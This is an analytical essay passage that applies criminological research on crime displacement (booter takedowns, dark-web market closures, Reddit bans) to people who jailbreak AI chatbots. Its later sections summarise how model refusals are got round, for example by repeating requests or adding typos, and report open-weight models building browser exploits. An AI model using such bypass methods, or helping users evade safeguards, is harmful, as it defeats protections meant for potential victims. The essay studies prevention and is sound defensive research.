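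The largest body of evidence concerns hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few addresses or street corners with the most crime. Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, of which 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Where studies measured effects on surrounding areas, the review found that the benefits spread to those areas. It covered research up to February 2017 (Campbell Collaboration, 2024). A 2018 report by a committee of the US National Academies also concluded that hot-spot policing reduces crime "without simply displacing" it (quoted in Braga and Weisburd, 2020). Braga and Weisburd note that criminologists now argue more about the size of the effect than about whether the method works, because the standard measure in the review made the effect look small.

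These reviews share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their averages can also hide exceptions, such as a foot-patrol operation in Newark, New Jersey, where Piza and O'Hara (2014) found significant displacement to other places and times. Several other foot-patrol studies found displacement for particular types of crime. Foot patrols may be easy to avoid because an officer on foot covers a small area for part of the day.

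### Why nearby crime can fall

Offenders who overestimate a measure's reach, like the children on the buses with a few cameras, also stay away from unprotected targets. If this explains diffusion, the benefit should be strongest close to the protected area. Two evaluations of burglary prevention schemes measured the benefit at several distances and found this pattern. In a Liverpool scheme, houses without the new security also became safer if they were near houses that had it.

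Offenders may not overestimate a scheme's reach for long, however. One who successfully burgles a house outside the scheme learns that it doesn't extend that far, and can tell others. Evaluations usually compare one period before a measure with one period after it, so they would miss an early benefit that later turned into displacement. Follow-up periods have also tended to be short, so how long diffusion lasts is mostly unknown.

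### What the evaluations could miss

Critics argue that researchers have found little displacement because they have looked for it where it is easiest to measure. Nearly half of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned movement to another place, usually the area immediately around the target. These figures would miss an offender who drives to another town or takes up internet fraud. The Center acknowledges that some displacement may be undetectable, because offenders can move to places whose police share no data or to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting. The published figures may therefore underestimate displacement.

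Looking for displaced crime over a wider area doesn't easily solve the problem. If 20 burglaries move into a neighbourhood that normally has 50, researchers will probably notice. The same 20 spread across a city with 10,000 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

The usual reply is that offenders tend to commit crimes near home and in places they already know, so a search of the surrounding streets should find most of the displaced crime. Travelling further also takes more time and involves more uncertainty, so offenders who have to do it may commit fewer crimes. A 2014 review of measures covering larger areas, where offenders would have had further to go, found no significant displacement overall. This reply works for burglary, but it depends on distance being an obstacle, and distance hardly matters to members of a closed online forum.

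The evidence against displacement is weaker when it comes to offenders changing their methods. Guerette and Bowers found 49 observations on this question, but judged that most of the studies were too poorly designed to answer it reliably. A 2004 evaluation by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield is a rare exception. It studied gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. Some burglars adapted by going in through the front or another way, though not immediately, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Seeing both effects required measuring how burglars got in as well as the total number of burglaries.

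Crime also sometimes shifts to a different offence or offender. A later review, CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, describes one study in which vehicle theft, bicycle theft, robbery and theft from people all increased after burglary security devices were introduced. It also describes how new security at the port of Rotterdam led to port employees becoming involved in cocaine smuggling, by bypassing security checks or supplying access cards and information. The new security made it harder for outsiders to get in, which made employees more valuable to traffickers.

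Offence totals also don't show benign displacement, such as a switch from burglary to pickpocketing. Some criminologists therefore suggest comparing the estimated cost of each crime to society, including the distress it causes. These estimates are rough but more informative than counting every offence equally.

Tracking individual offenders would answer the critics better than counting crimes around a protected place. Researchers could identify people who had offended in an area, then use police records to see where, how and how often they offended after a prevention measure began. The 2014 reviewers knew of no evaluation that had done this. However, police records cover only offenders who get caught, and those who successfully change methods may be the least likely to appear in them.

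## What happened when online markets and communities were closed

Distance is an obstacle for burglars, but users of a closed website only have to type another address. If distance is the main limit on displacement, closing a website should achieve very little. Researchers have tested this by studying what happened after police closed dark-web drug markets and services that sell attacks on internet connections, and after Reddit banned hateful forums.

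This evidence is in some ways better than the evidence on burglary, because websites leave records of sales, visits and posts, including many that no victim would report. But a website serves people all over the world, so there is rarely an unaffected control area, which the weighted displacement quotient needs. Most of these studies instead compare activity after a closure with earlier trends, which makes it harder to rule out other causes.

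### Attack-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many victims are gamers, and customers often use a booter to knock an opponent offline. Using a booter this way is illegal in most countries, but many customers have thought it was legal.

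*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police action against booters with weekly counts of attacks. The counts came from decoy servers that attackers tried to use and from the running totals that booters display to impress customers. A statistical model predicted the number of attacks from the season and the upward trend. The researchers then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the prediction and found five, each of which began around the time of a well-known event. The last column of the table below is the size of each fall multiplied by its length, which gives the number of normal weeks' worth of attacks that did not happen.

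| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| An American court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
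| The FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The researchers found the falls first and matched them to events afterwards, so some of the matches could be coincidences. They doubt that the Mirai sentencing explains the whole fall in October 2018, because other events were disrupting the market at the time and reports of court cases had no consistent effect.

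Collier and colleagues call the December 2018 operation the most effective by some margin. On these figures, though, closing the HackForums section had a larger total effect, even though it took no booters offline. It removed the central place where customers found and compared booters. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before closing in April 2018, and later imitators failed. Sellers moved to separate Discord and Telegram channels.

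The seizure of Webstresser had a much smaller effect, probably because its customers could easily use another booter. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in retaliation against the Dutch police who had led the operation. Wortley's warning about provoking committed offenders seems to apply here.

The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters. As the market recovered, the third ended up with about 60% of it, which is clear evidence of displacement. Smaller booters gained less, partly because a sudden influx of customers can overwhelm them. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The booters' own attack totals then rose faster than the number of attacks on the decoy servers. Collier and colleagues think this was because booters were switching to a kind of attack that the decoys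 couldn't detect.

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same operation using traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned under a new domain name.

### The British advertising campaign

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned young users that the attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. On the researchers' index, the slope of the trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 for British targets and rose from 5.3 to 6.8 for American targets. Attacks on British targets began to grow again in August, about two months after the adverts stopped.

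The campaign left every booter available to anyone who ignored the adverts. Collier and colleagues therefore think that it put off new customers rather than changing the habits of existing ones. The American figures provide a comparison that the other interventions lack, although the data record the locations of victims, not attackers. The British vDOS sentence came at almost the same time as the first adverts and might explain a brief fall, but probably not six months without growth.

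*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the adverts at only a few thousand pounds and reports that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed, short-term effects. The British result may therefore be unusually good.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues evaluated a much larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domain names of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. The police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers ran, so the researchers could see how many people still came and which other seized sites they tried.

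| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

The models behind the 20–40% estimate imply falls of 13% to 43%, depending on the dataset. These figures could overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four datasets recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank booters before the seizures, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

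The booters that returned lost most of their visitors. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while their replacements received about 5,000, even though most had almost the same name. But the number of attacks recovered. Two major booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small booters made up the difference.

Many customers already knew of other sites, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, which suggests that most customers were not very skilled or worried about the police. Some didn't notice the seizure, and their software kept sending requests to the seized sites for months.

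The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. These attracted 7,001 visits in two months, but traffic dropped to almost nothing about a week after its peak. The warnings and seizures seemed to affect what people believed. On HackForums, members talked more about arrest and were much less likely to describe booters as legal than five years earlier. Some operators left the business, including one who offered the booter's source code for sale, but the number of attacks did not stay down for long.

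Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024, and ThreatCluster's *Global Crackdown on DDoS-for-Hire Services* describes an operation in April 2026 that took down 53 domains and warned more than 75,000 users. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the 2026 operation. An evaluation would be a good test of whether warning that many customers directly makes the effect last longer.

### Drug markets on the dark web

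Dark-web drug markets resemble ordinary shopping sites, with listings and customer reviews. Reviews matter because a buyer who gets cheated can't go to the police. When a market closes, its reviews disappear, but sellers can keep some of their reputation by using the same name and PGP key on the next market. A PGP key is a cryptographic key that lets them prove they are the same seller.

Early closures seem to have mainly moved sellers to other markets. The FBI shut the first big market, Silk Road, in October 2013. Within six weeks, the number of dealers had doubled on one rival and more than quadrupled on another, according to research cited in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017). These figures don't show whether total sales changed.

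Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied the next major operation, Operation Onymous, in which European and American police closed three large markets in November 2014. Two others, Agora and Evolution, survived. An independent researcher had been saving copies of all five, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni had data for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. They estimated sales from the number of customer reviews.

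Sales fell for about nine weeks, including on Agora and Evolution, where fewer new dealers also signed up. The operation therefore produced some diffusion of benefits. Sales then rose far above their previous level. Drug prices hardly changed, although in economic theory dealers charge more when their work becomes riskier. Buyers seem to have adapted by using fewer dealers, presumably ones they trusted.

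The results for individual dealers look very different. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution, the two surviving markets, four weeks later, and 8% after twelve weeks. Of the dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, 75% were still selling after four weeks. On this measure, the operation put almost all of the affected dealers out of business.

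Two likely explanations would reconcile this with the recovery in sales. Other dealers may have taken over the customers, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would call replacement. Or the same dealers may have come back under new names, which the researchers could not have detected because they matched dealers by name. The saved copies were also incomplete. The markets had been growing quickly before the operation, so some of the later sales would probably have happened anyway.

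*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a study of 39 markets, allows a rough comparison between a police operation and a theft by a market's own operators. The number of seller names fell by 627 after the police operation, Onymous, and by 910 after Evolution's operators closed the market in 2015 and disappeared with their customers' money. Evolution was the largest market by then, so it had more sellers to lose, but the loss of trust may also have contributed to the larger drop.

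### AlphaBay and Hansa

On about 4 July 2017, the FBI took the online market AlphaBay offline without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police were already secretly running. The police had turned off the encryption of private messages, which let them read details such as buyers' home addresses. They shut Hansa on about 20 July and announced that they had controlled it for 27 days.

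van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at who arrived at Dream Market, which became the largest market after the closures. It had been gaining about 20 users a day, and from July it gained more than 60. The researchers identified 220 sellers who registered in July and August and used a search engine for dark-web markets to check where they had sold before:

| Previous market | Share of Dream Market's new sellers |
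|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No record of earlier sales | 40% |

(The paper's text gives 40% for AlphaBay, but its chart and its count of 131 sellers with a history imply 50%.)

Two-thirds of the 131 sellers with a history kept both their name and their key, so they could keep their reputation. Sellers began arriving from AlphaBay immediately after it closed. When Hansa closed, hardly any identifiable Hansa sellers arrived, but the number of sellers with no history started to rise. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities because the police might know them.

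The timing supports this interpretation, but the low share from Hansa is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hansa was far smaller than AlphaBay and would have supplied few sellers in any case. Some of the sellers without a history may also have been real beginners. The study followed the sellers for only a few weeks after Hansa closed, which is too short to show whether those who started again did less business.

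If the interpretation is right, displacement still happened, but sellers who started again had no reviews and had to compete with sellers who had hundreds. An ordinary closure doesn't put sellers at that disadvantage, and a recent case suggests that this is still true. In June 2025, European police closed Archetyp, a market with more than half a million users. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* reports that Archetyp's sellers reappeared within hours, used their keys to prove who they were, and moved to the rival markets Abacus and TorZon.

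### Banned communities on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist r/CoonTown. In *You can't stay here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues used more than 100 million posts and comments to study what the members did next. They compiled lists of words characteristic of the two forums and counted how often former members used those words elsewhere on Reddit.

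More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hateful language, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The ban therefore caused very little displacement within Reddit. One possible reason is that people had been following the customs of the banned forums and then adopted those of the new ones, where moderators and other members were less tolerant.

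The study could not show what people did after leaving Reddit. BBC News' *Reddit Troll Ban Helped Cut Hateful Speech* suggests that some of the hate speech may have moved to darker parts of the internet. A word count can also miss people who express the same views in different words.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. The moderators of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, had prepared for a ban by creating a separate website and advertising it at the top of the forum. After Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who resent their lack of sexual relationships, its founder set up another website, and members organised the move on Discord. Both communities had leaders and a place to go, so they had a better chance of surviving than most.

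Both communities survived but shrank, with fewer posts, active members and newcomers. The people who moved from r/The_Donald also used more hostile and radical language than before. A ban can therefore reduce how many people come across a community while making the remaining discussion worse. Which effect matters more depends on whether most of the harm comes from casual members or from a few extreme ones.

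### Why some closures had longer effects

Online markets recovered faster than the evidence from physical places would suggest, but not necessarily because the same people came back. For a closure to have a lasting effect where newcomers keep arriving, it also has to affect people who weren't there when it happened. The HackForums closure may have had a relatively long effect because someone who became curious about booters two months later still had no obvious place to compare them. The British adverts also reached newcomers, but only while the NCA kept paying for them.

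Switching websites can take effort even though it involves no travel. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. Only the payment had become less convenient. This is good evidence that a small obstacle can stop casual customers, although vDOS probably remained profitable. Customers whose booter closes face no such obstacle if they already know another one.

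Closing a supplier has a wider effect when others depend on it. Some booters are only shopfronts that resell attacks from a larger one, and several small booters disappeared when police seized Webstresser. In the data from the 2022 and 2023 seizures, ten booters handled 97% of the kind of automated requests that resellers use. A market like this should be easy to disrupt, but only if the police close the most important suppliers together. The police left the two largest booters running, so customers still had an alternative as good as what they had lost.

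Undermining trust seems to work best when people fear that the police already know something about them. Hansa's sellers had spent weeks sending messages that the police could read, and their only protection was to take a new name. Visitors to the NCA's fake booters had revealed much less, which may be why the effect was so brief. The tactic also becomes less effective as sellers and customers learn to look for it.

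Repeated closures may work less well because the people who remain are more committed. Vu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the second wave of seizures had so little effect. They also mention a harassment forum that several technology companies tried to force offline in 2022, but which recovered within a few months. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers argue that it would be a success if booters changed from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. That is reasonable for booters, because most attacks last only a few minutes and the harm comes mainly from their number. The same change would be much less reassuring for an offence where a few determined people could do serious damage.

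## Applying the displacement findings to each group of jailbreakers

Many booter customers already knew of another site to use, but the sellers in Jersey City thought other streets were worse. The effect of a preventive measure therefore depends heavily on the best alternative still available. For a jailbreaker, that alternative is usually another company's model or an open-weight one, and how good it is depends on what the person wants.

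### A simple model of the choice

An attempt at jailbreaking has some chance of success, p. If it works, the result is worth V to the person. The attempt costs c in time, money and risk, whether it works or not. On average, it pays:

p × V − c

The person compares this figure with the same figure for every other option they know about, including doing nothing, for which the figure is zero. The cost, c, includes risk. For someone who would lose $10,000 if the police traced a request, each extra percentage point in the chance of being traced adds $100 to c.

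In Cornish and Clarke's account, offenders decide quickly and with poor information, so their choices depend on their estimates of variables such as p and c. A post claiming that no patch ever holds raises its readers' estimate of p even if the claim is false. A warning can raise a user's estimate of c without making the model harder to jailbreak.

Consider a seller whose product depends on jailbreaking a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. All the figures here are invented for illustration:

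| Option | p | V | c | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model before the provider hardens it | 0.8 | $500 | $100 | $300 |
| Closed model afterwards | 0.3 | $500 | $300 | −$150 |
| Open-weight model | 0.95 | $200 | $80 | $110 |

The seller starts with the closed model because it yields a gain of $300, compared with $110 for the open-weight model. After the hardening, the seller switches to the open-weight model, keeping 37% of the original gain and giving customers a worse product. Someone who only counted jailbreak services would miss these losses and conclude that displacement was complete, since the seller is still in business.

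Weaker hardening could have had a smaller effect without any displacement. If p had fallen only to 0.6 and c had stayed the same, the seller would have kept jailbreaking the closed model for $200. Once p falls below 0.42, the seller earns more from the open-weight model and switches to it, so hardening the closed model further doesn't reduce this seller's earnings any more.

The result also depends on how good the open-weight model is. If its output were worth $400, the seller would earn $300 and lose nothing by switching. If it were worth less than about $84, the seller would give up.

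### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure this gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability, as did the research organisation Epoch AI. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines many tests.

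| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

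Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less. Someone who wants complete privacy may therefore have to accept a model several months behind one they could use on a rented server.

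The number of months by which open models lag behind closed ones doesn't show how much a jailbreaker loses by switching to an open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both kinds of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Those tasks include most of what jailbreakers seem to want, such as a story or a phishing email.

The difference is much larger for difficult hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran an attacker's code, while the best models did so about 20 times. The security company Irregular's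 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model lacked reliability over long operations more than it lacked basic knowledge.

The lag also makes temporal displacement possible. A person who can't get an answer from a closed model today may be able to get it from an open-weight one in three to seven months. AISI treats this period as time for defenders to prepare. Waiting works for someone whose task has a fixed difficulty, such as exploiting a known, unpatched flaw. It works less well for a seller, because customers will expect more by then.

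An open-weight developer can make its model a worse substitute before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), but kept its general coding skills. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months later. It might have done even better without the curbs, but they did not keep it far behind the leading models.

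### What differs from burglary

Someone who finds a jailbreak can share it with thousands of people for free, whereas a burglar who learns to open a difficult lock still has to visit each house. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models would cost more than $14,000 to find with its method. A $14,000 search would work out to $14 per person if 1,000 people used the jailbreak before the provider blocked it, and $1,400 per person if only ten did. Blocking a jailbreak quickly can therefore matter as much as making it hard to find.

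The same jailbreak may also work on several models, so a person who switches doesn't always have to start again. However, very few of the jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues collected worked broadly across three models.

The largest difference is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. After a burglary, the owner of a neighbouring house can fit a better lock, but when a developer releases a safer version of an open-weight model, people can keep using the old one. Each strong release therefore permanently improves what people can switch to, and a 2025 study of displacement may understate how much benefit people could keep by switching in 2026.

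### Predictions for five groups

Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests adding a fifth motive to the four: wanting a particular answer that the model refuses to give. People with this motive may have no interest in jailbreaking itself or in arguing about the rule.

| Group | Most promising mechanism | Likely substitute | Quality of the substitute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curious | Reduce reward | Another well-defended model or a bounty | Good | Interviews and a survey, but no trial |
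| Objectors | Reduce provocation and remove excuses | A more permissive model | Good for most, poor for campaigners | Studies of reactions to refusals |
| People who want a refused answer | Reduce provocation, or warn them if the request is illegal | A second free chatbot | Often as good | Trials of warnings elsewhere, but nothing on switching |
| Sellers | Raise effort | An open-weight model | Fair and improving | Forum posts and investigations |
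| People who intend harm | Raise risk and reduce reward | An open-weight model on private or rented hardware | Good for fraud, weaker for difficult hacking | Individual cases, but no rates |

### The curious

For people who enjoy the puzzle, V can rise with difficulty. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* describes technical skill as a source of status in hacker culture, and a jailbreak that took four hours shows more skill than one that took a minute.

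Suppose an easy jailbreak has a p of 0.9, a V of 10 and a c of 2, in arbitrary units. Its expected net value is 7. The provider then hardens the model, so p falls to 0.3 and c rises to 5, but V rises to 60. The expected net value is now 13, so the hardened model is the more attractive target. If p falls further, to 0.05, the expected net value drops to −2. Raising the effort required could therefore encourage attempts while a model is hard but still beatable, and begin to deter them once success is very unlikely.

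Some people would keep trying even then, as hundreds did in Anthropic's public contest. But the contest lasted only a week and offered a prize, so it doesn't show how long people would persist for fun. Dabblers, like many in the British survey, probably give up much sooner.

For people who jailbreak models for the challenge, blocking a jailbreak soon after its author publishes it should reduce the reward without making the puzzle more interesting. A company could also publicly credit people who report jailbreaks privately. An uncensored open-weight model is a poor substitute for this group because it has no safeguards to defeat. They are more likely to move to another company's well-defended model, or to a bounty, which would be benign displacement.

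### The objectors

For people who think a refusal was wrong, fewer mistaken refusals and approved access remain more promising than extra obstacles.

Novelists often have a good substitute in a more permissive model, which will write a violent scene without their having to argue for it. If the scene is harmless, the switch hurts only the company that lost a customer.

Campaigners such as Pliny, by contrast, want to show that a particular company's safeguards don't work. Jailbreaking an uncensored model wouldn't show that, so they have a reason to stay with the hardest targets. They will probably stop only if they lose interest or the company abandons most of its refusals.

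The evidence for this group is indirect, because nobody seems to have shown that a better refusal leads to fewer jailbreaks.

### People who want a particular refused answer

These people get no pleasure from jailbreaking, so making it harder should deter them more than it deters the curious. But many of them already use a second chatbot, which may answer without a jailbreak.

People who want explicit fiction or general information can often switch to another chatbot that is about as good, so hardening one model will mostly move these requests elsewhere rather than prevent them. A provider can still have good reasons to refuse, such as keeping sexual content away from children, but refusing is unlikely to make the content scarce.

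Prevention should work better where every convenient model refuses and the request is illegal. The trials on fake pornography sites suggest that a truthful warning would make some people turn back. Switching to another chatbot doesn't by itself remove a user's new belief about the risk, although nobody knows whether the belief lasts until the user switches.

### The sellers

The choice model fits sellers best, because they have customers, prices and bills. Forum members' complaints about short-lived jailbreaks suggest that c has risen. Instead of jailbreaking a model, sellers can build on an open-weight one, as Sophos thought Luciferus did.

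The invented figures may overstate how much a seller loses by switching. Luciferus advertised subscriptions to its open-weight product at prices within the range Kriminal charged for a product based mainly on a jailbroken Grok. If customers pay similar prices for both, the open-weight product is worth much more than two-fifths of the jailbroken one. However, these are only asking prices, and most customers can't tell how good a model is before they pay.

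Costs may also favour switching. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack, but a seller who mainly supplies phishing emails may not need a more capable model.

Hardening a closed model can't stop people who sell access to open-weight models. Action against their web hosts and payment companies could, if it shuts down the largest suppliers, which the booter seizures failed to do.

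### People who intend harm

Account checks and cooperation with the police should raise c most for this group. But they also make a private model more attractive, so they may displace jailbreaking as well as deter it.

Refusals by open-weight models are a small obstacle. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, between 64% and 100% of the time, and failed against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But AISI also found that refusals rarely got in its way when it tested open-weight models, and that repeating a refused request was enough to get past the refusal.

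GLM-5.3 is already good enough for some serious attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could read the files on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to load a web page. Delivering the fixes faster would have prevented these attacks, but hardening ChatGPT or Claude would not have.

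What offenders can use instead of a jailbroken closed model depends on the offence. Fraud needs fluent text, which many models can write. For sexual images of children, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* cites research showing that offenders retrain models themselves to get round the restrictions. Breaking into a well-defended network still seems to require a leading model, so hardening closed models should prevent more harm of this kind, at least until open-weight models catch up. None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects.

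The providers' reports show that some of these people switch, but not how many give up. For an offence that could kill many people, even a low rate of displacement might be too high, because one person with a good enough substitute could do most of the harm.

### Where the benefits could spread

A safeguard on one model could also reduce jailbreaking on others. The most direct way to achieve this is for companies to share the jailbreaks they discover, so that a method reported to one company stops working on all of their models.

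Shared defences could work well among hosted models, but they would not reach people running old copies of open-weight ones. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one hacking attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't. That is a strong reply where every hospital has to update its own computers, but a chatbot company can update one model for all its users at once.

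A patch may also block jailbreaks that the provider has never seen, if they resemble one it has seen. OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 stopped many jailbreaks at once, although adding typing errors made some of them work again. A company could measure this diffusion by training the patch on half of a set of related jailbreaks and testing it on the other half.

The third possibility is to make detection uncertain, as on the buses with only a few cameras. A provider could announce that it reviews some accounts closely without saying which ones. This would probably work best on people who fear prosecution. It would also worry innocent users with embarrassing questions, and the fear could fade if nobody seemed to get caught.

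### The missing study

A study of displacement needs to follow prohibited answers across models, before and after one provider strengthens its safeguards. Suppose a company introduces a new classifier for hacking requests. Researchers could adapt the three areas from the burglary studies:

| Area | What to count each week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target: the hardened model | Prohibited hacking answers in a random sample of conversations | Reviewers will miss well-disguised requests |
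| Nearby: rival hosted models | The same, using the same definition | Rivals may not cooperate |
| Nearby: open-weight models | Volunteers' private use, and the models behind services that researchers buy | Serious offenders won't volunteer |
| Control: another subject with unchanged safeguards, such as adult fiction | Prohibited answers on all the models | Some people may change subjects |

The researchers should count prohibited answers rather than attempts, because a stronger safeguard can make one frustrated person try 20 times. The companies would also need the same definition of a prohibited answer. Otherwise, the count would miss answers that one company prohibits but people get from another company that permits them. The companies could give weekly totals to an independent body such as AISI without handing over the conversations.

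Suppose the hardened model's prohibited answers fall from 1,000 a week to 400, those from the alternatives rise from 500 to 700, and those from the control stay level. The weighted displacement quotient is then −0.33, meaning that a third of the reduction reappeared in the alternatives. If the replacement answers were only 40% as useful, jailbreakers would have recovered about 13% of the benefit they lost. Independent experts could estimate relative usefulness by rating a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

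Adult fiction is a reasonable control because its users probably overlap little with people seeking malware, and both groups grow as more people use chatbots. It would stop being a good control if the company also banned more accounts that month. Researchers could guard against this by adding a second control subject and checking that the two had risen and fallen together for several months beforehand.

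Applying the new classifier to a random half of accounts would provide better evidence of what individuals do, but it would miss part of the effect on communities because people in the two halves would keep sharing jailbreaks with each other. Introducing the classifier one language at a time might capture more of that effect, since people mostly share jailbreaks with others who can read them, so the two designs would complement each other.

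Researchers could learn a lot from volunteers about the curious, the objectors and people who want a refused answer. If the British survey is a guide, a panel of 2,000 weekly users might include 500 who had tried to get round a refusal. To study sellers, researchers could buy from the same services every month and record each one's price, quality and underlying model, as Lin and colleagues did once. They would still learn almost nothing about offenders who run a private model.

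The study could also test the choice model. Before the classifier is deployed, the researchers would estimate p, V and c for each alternative and publish a prediction of which one each group would switch to. New open-weight models would provide a second test. If people treat them as substitutes for closed models, attempts to jailbreak closed models should fall after a strong open-weight model is released, even if no safeguard has changed.

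### Whether the framework treats dissent as crime

A critic could object that all this assumes the companies' rules are right. Words such as "offender", "prevention" and "benefit" come from the study of burglary, which almost everyone agrees is wrong. A jailbreak is anything that gets round a refusal, so the term would also cover persuading a censored chatbot to describe a massacre that the government denies. Counting a fall in jailbreaks of that kind as a success would mean using criminology to support censorship. Parliaments make criminal law and courts review it, whereas a company can write a usage policy alone and change it overnight.

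The theory behind situational crime prevention describes how people respond to their circumstances, and Clarke and Cornish applied it to padded expenses as well as robbery. It does not always favour more restriction. One of its methods is reducing provocation, which can mean dropping a bad rule, and a high rate of jailbreaking by harmless people is useful evidence that a rule is bad.

Situational crime prevention can be used to predict whether a measure will reduce a kind of behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is harmful. Researchers studying displacement should therefore count harmful and harmless answers separately. They should record a novelist's move to a model that will write the scene as a drawback of the safeguard, and a fraudster's move to a model that will write the scam as a failure to prevent harm.
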